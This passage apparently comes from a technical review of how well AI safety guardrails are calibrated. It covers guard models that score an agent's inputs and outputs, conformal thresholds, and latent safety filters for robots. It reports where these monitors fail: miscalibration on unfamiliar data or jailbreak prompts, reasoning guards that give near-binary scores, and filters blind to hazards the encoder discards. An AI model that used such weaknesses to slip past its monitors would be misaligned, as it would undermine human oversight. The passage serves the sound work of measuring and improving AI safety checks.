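The fall in recall shows that the models miss many risks when they have to answer yes or no, but not that their probabilities would be wrong. Suppose actions three steps ahead each have a 30% chance of being harmful. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would assign each a probability of 30%. If it had to choose the more likely answer, it would answer "no" every time and have a recall of zero. With a 1% veto threshold, it would catch all of these harms. High recall would not prove calibration either, since a model that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

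The guardrail in the online tests produced numerical scores, but the study doesn't compare them with how often harm occurred. In one household run, the guardrail gave a score of 0.45 to pouring water next to a live power strip. The score was below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the action, which then failed the safety check. If the score is a probability, 45% may have been a reasonable estimate and the threshold far too high, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

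### Measured calibration of guard models

Direct measurements of calibration exist mainly for guard models, which classify a language model's inputs or outputs. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

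Some of the errors are small. *ProbGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' Markov-chain monitor of the same name, estimates the risk of an answer from the language model's output probabilities and had an error of 2.5% in one test. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. Rescaling the guard's scores with a single constant reduced the error to 1.5%.

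The same paper found that a guard that reasons before it answers gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left hardly any room to adjust a threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A conformal threshold would have the same difficulty, because it cannot separate cases with tied scores.

A guard can classify well and still be less well calibrated than others. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error on held-out benchmarks, 8.8%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable.

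Errors can be much larger on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct. Over 13 datasets held out from training, the best average error was 20.6%. The estimates were still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. Conformal calibration could use this ranking, but the operator would need labelled cases from the new domain. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. The guard models were generally worse calibrated when judging the prompts than when judging the responses. The paper suggests that the attacks change prompts more than responses.

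These figures come from different models and tasks, so the gap between 4.3% and 20.6% does not measure the effect of a shift. No published work reports calibration error before and after a shift for the predictive guardrails above. The closest substitute is DreamGuard's false-alarm rate, which rose from 3.7% to 29.4%, but that measures only how often the guardrail interrupts safe runs.

A low calibration error can also hide dangerous mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) makes this point about detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. A single error figure for all cases doesn't show where in the score range the mistakes are. Even the guardrail in the running example has a calibration error of zero.

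### Robots with learned world models

Robotics researchers have combined learned world models with conformal thresholds more directly. In a latent safety filter, the world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. The filter overrides actions that would lead to danger.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a latent safety filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Their version also treats high uncertainty in the world model as a danger, and uses conformal prediction to set the cut-off. In simulations and on a real robot arm, it detected potentially unsafe situations early and proposed safe actions.

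Using a world model's uncertainty to catch its errors depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead measures the errors by comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a set of plausible states, and the filter acts on the worst state in the set. The method guarantees how often the set covers the prediction error over the long run, but this doesn't directly limit how often the robot causes harm.

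If the latent state leaves out the hazard, comparing latent states won't reveal it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter "can tell apart only what the encoder keeps" when it compresses the images. A conformal threshold can still limit the failures that such a filter accepts, but only by making it refuse safe actions that look the same as unsafe ones, as the guardrail with a single estimate had to do.

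*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) comes closest to producing the kind of estimate a probabilistic guardrail needs. It forecasts a robot's future latent states from images, estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe, and calibrates this estimate with conformal methods. It also adapts the predictor to new conditions without new labels.

Nobody has published a comparable test of how often the Bayesian harm bound underestimates harm for a language-model agent or a robot, even without a distribution shift. The only published measurements of the bound come from toy problems such as the exploding bandit, where the true theory was always among the candidates.
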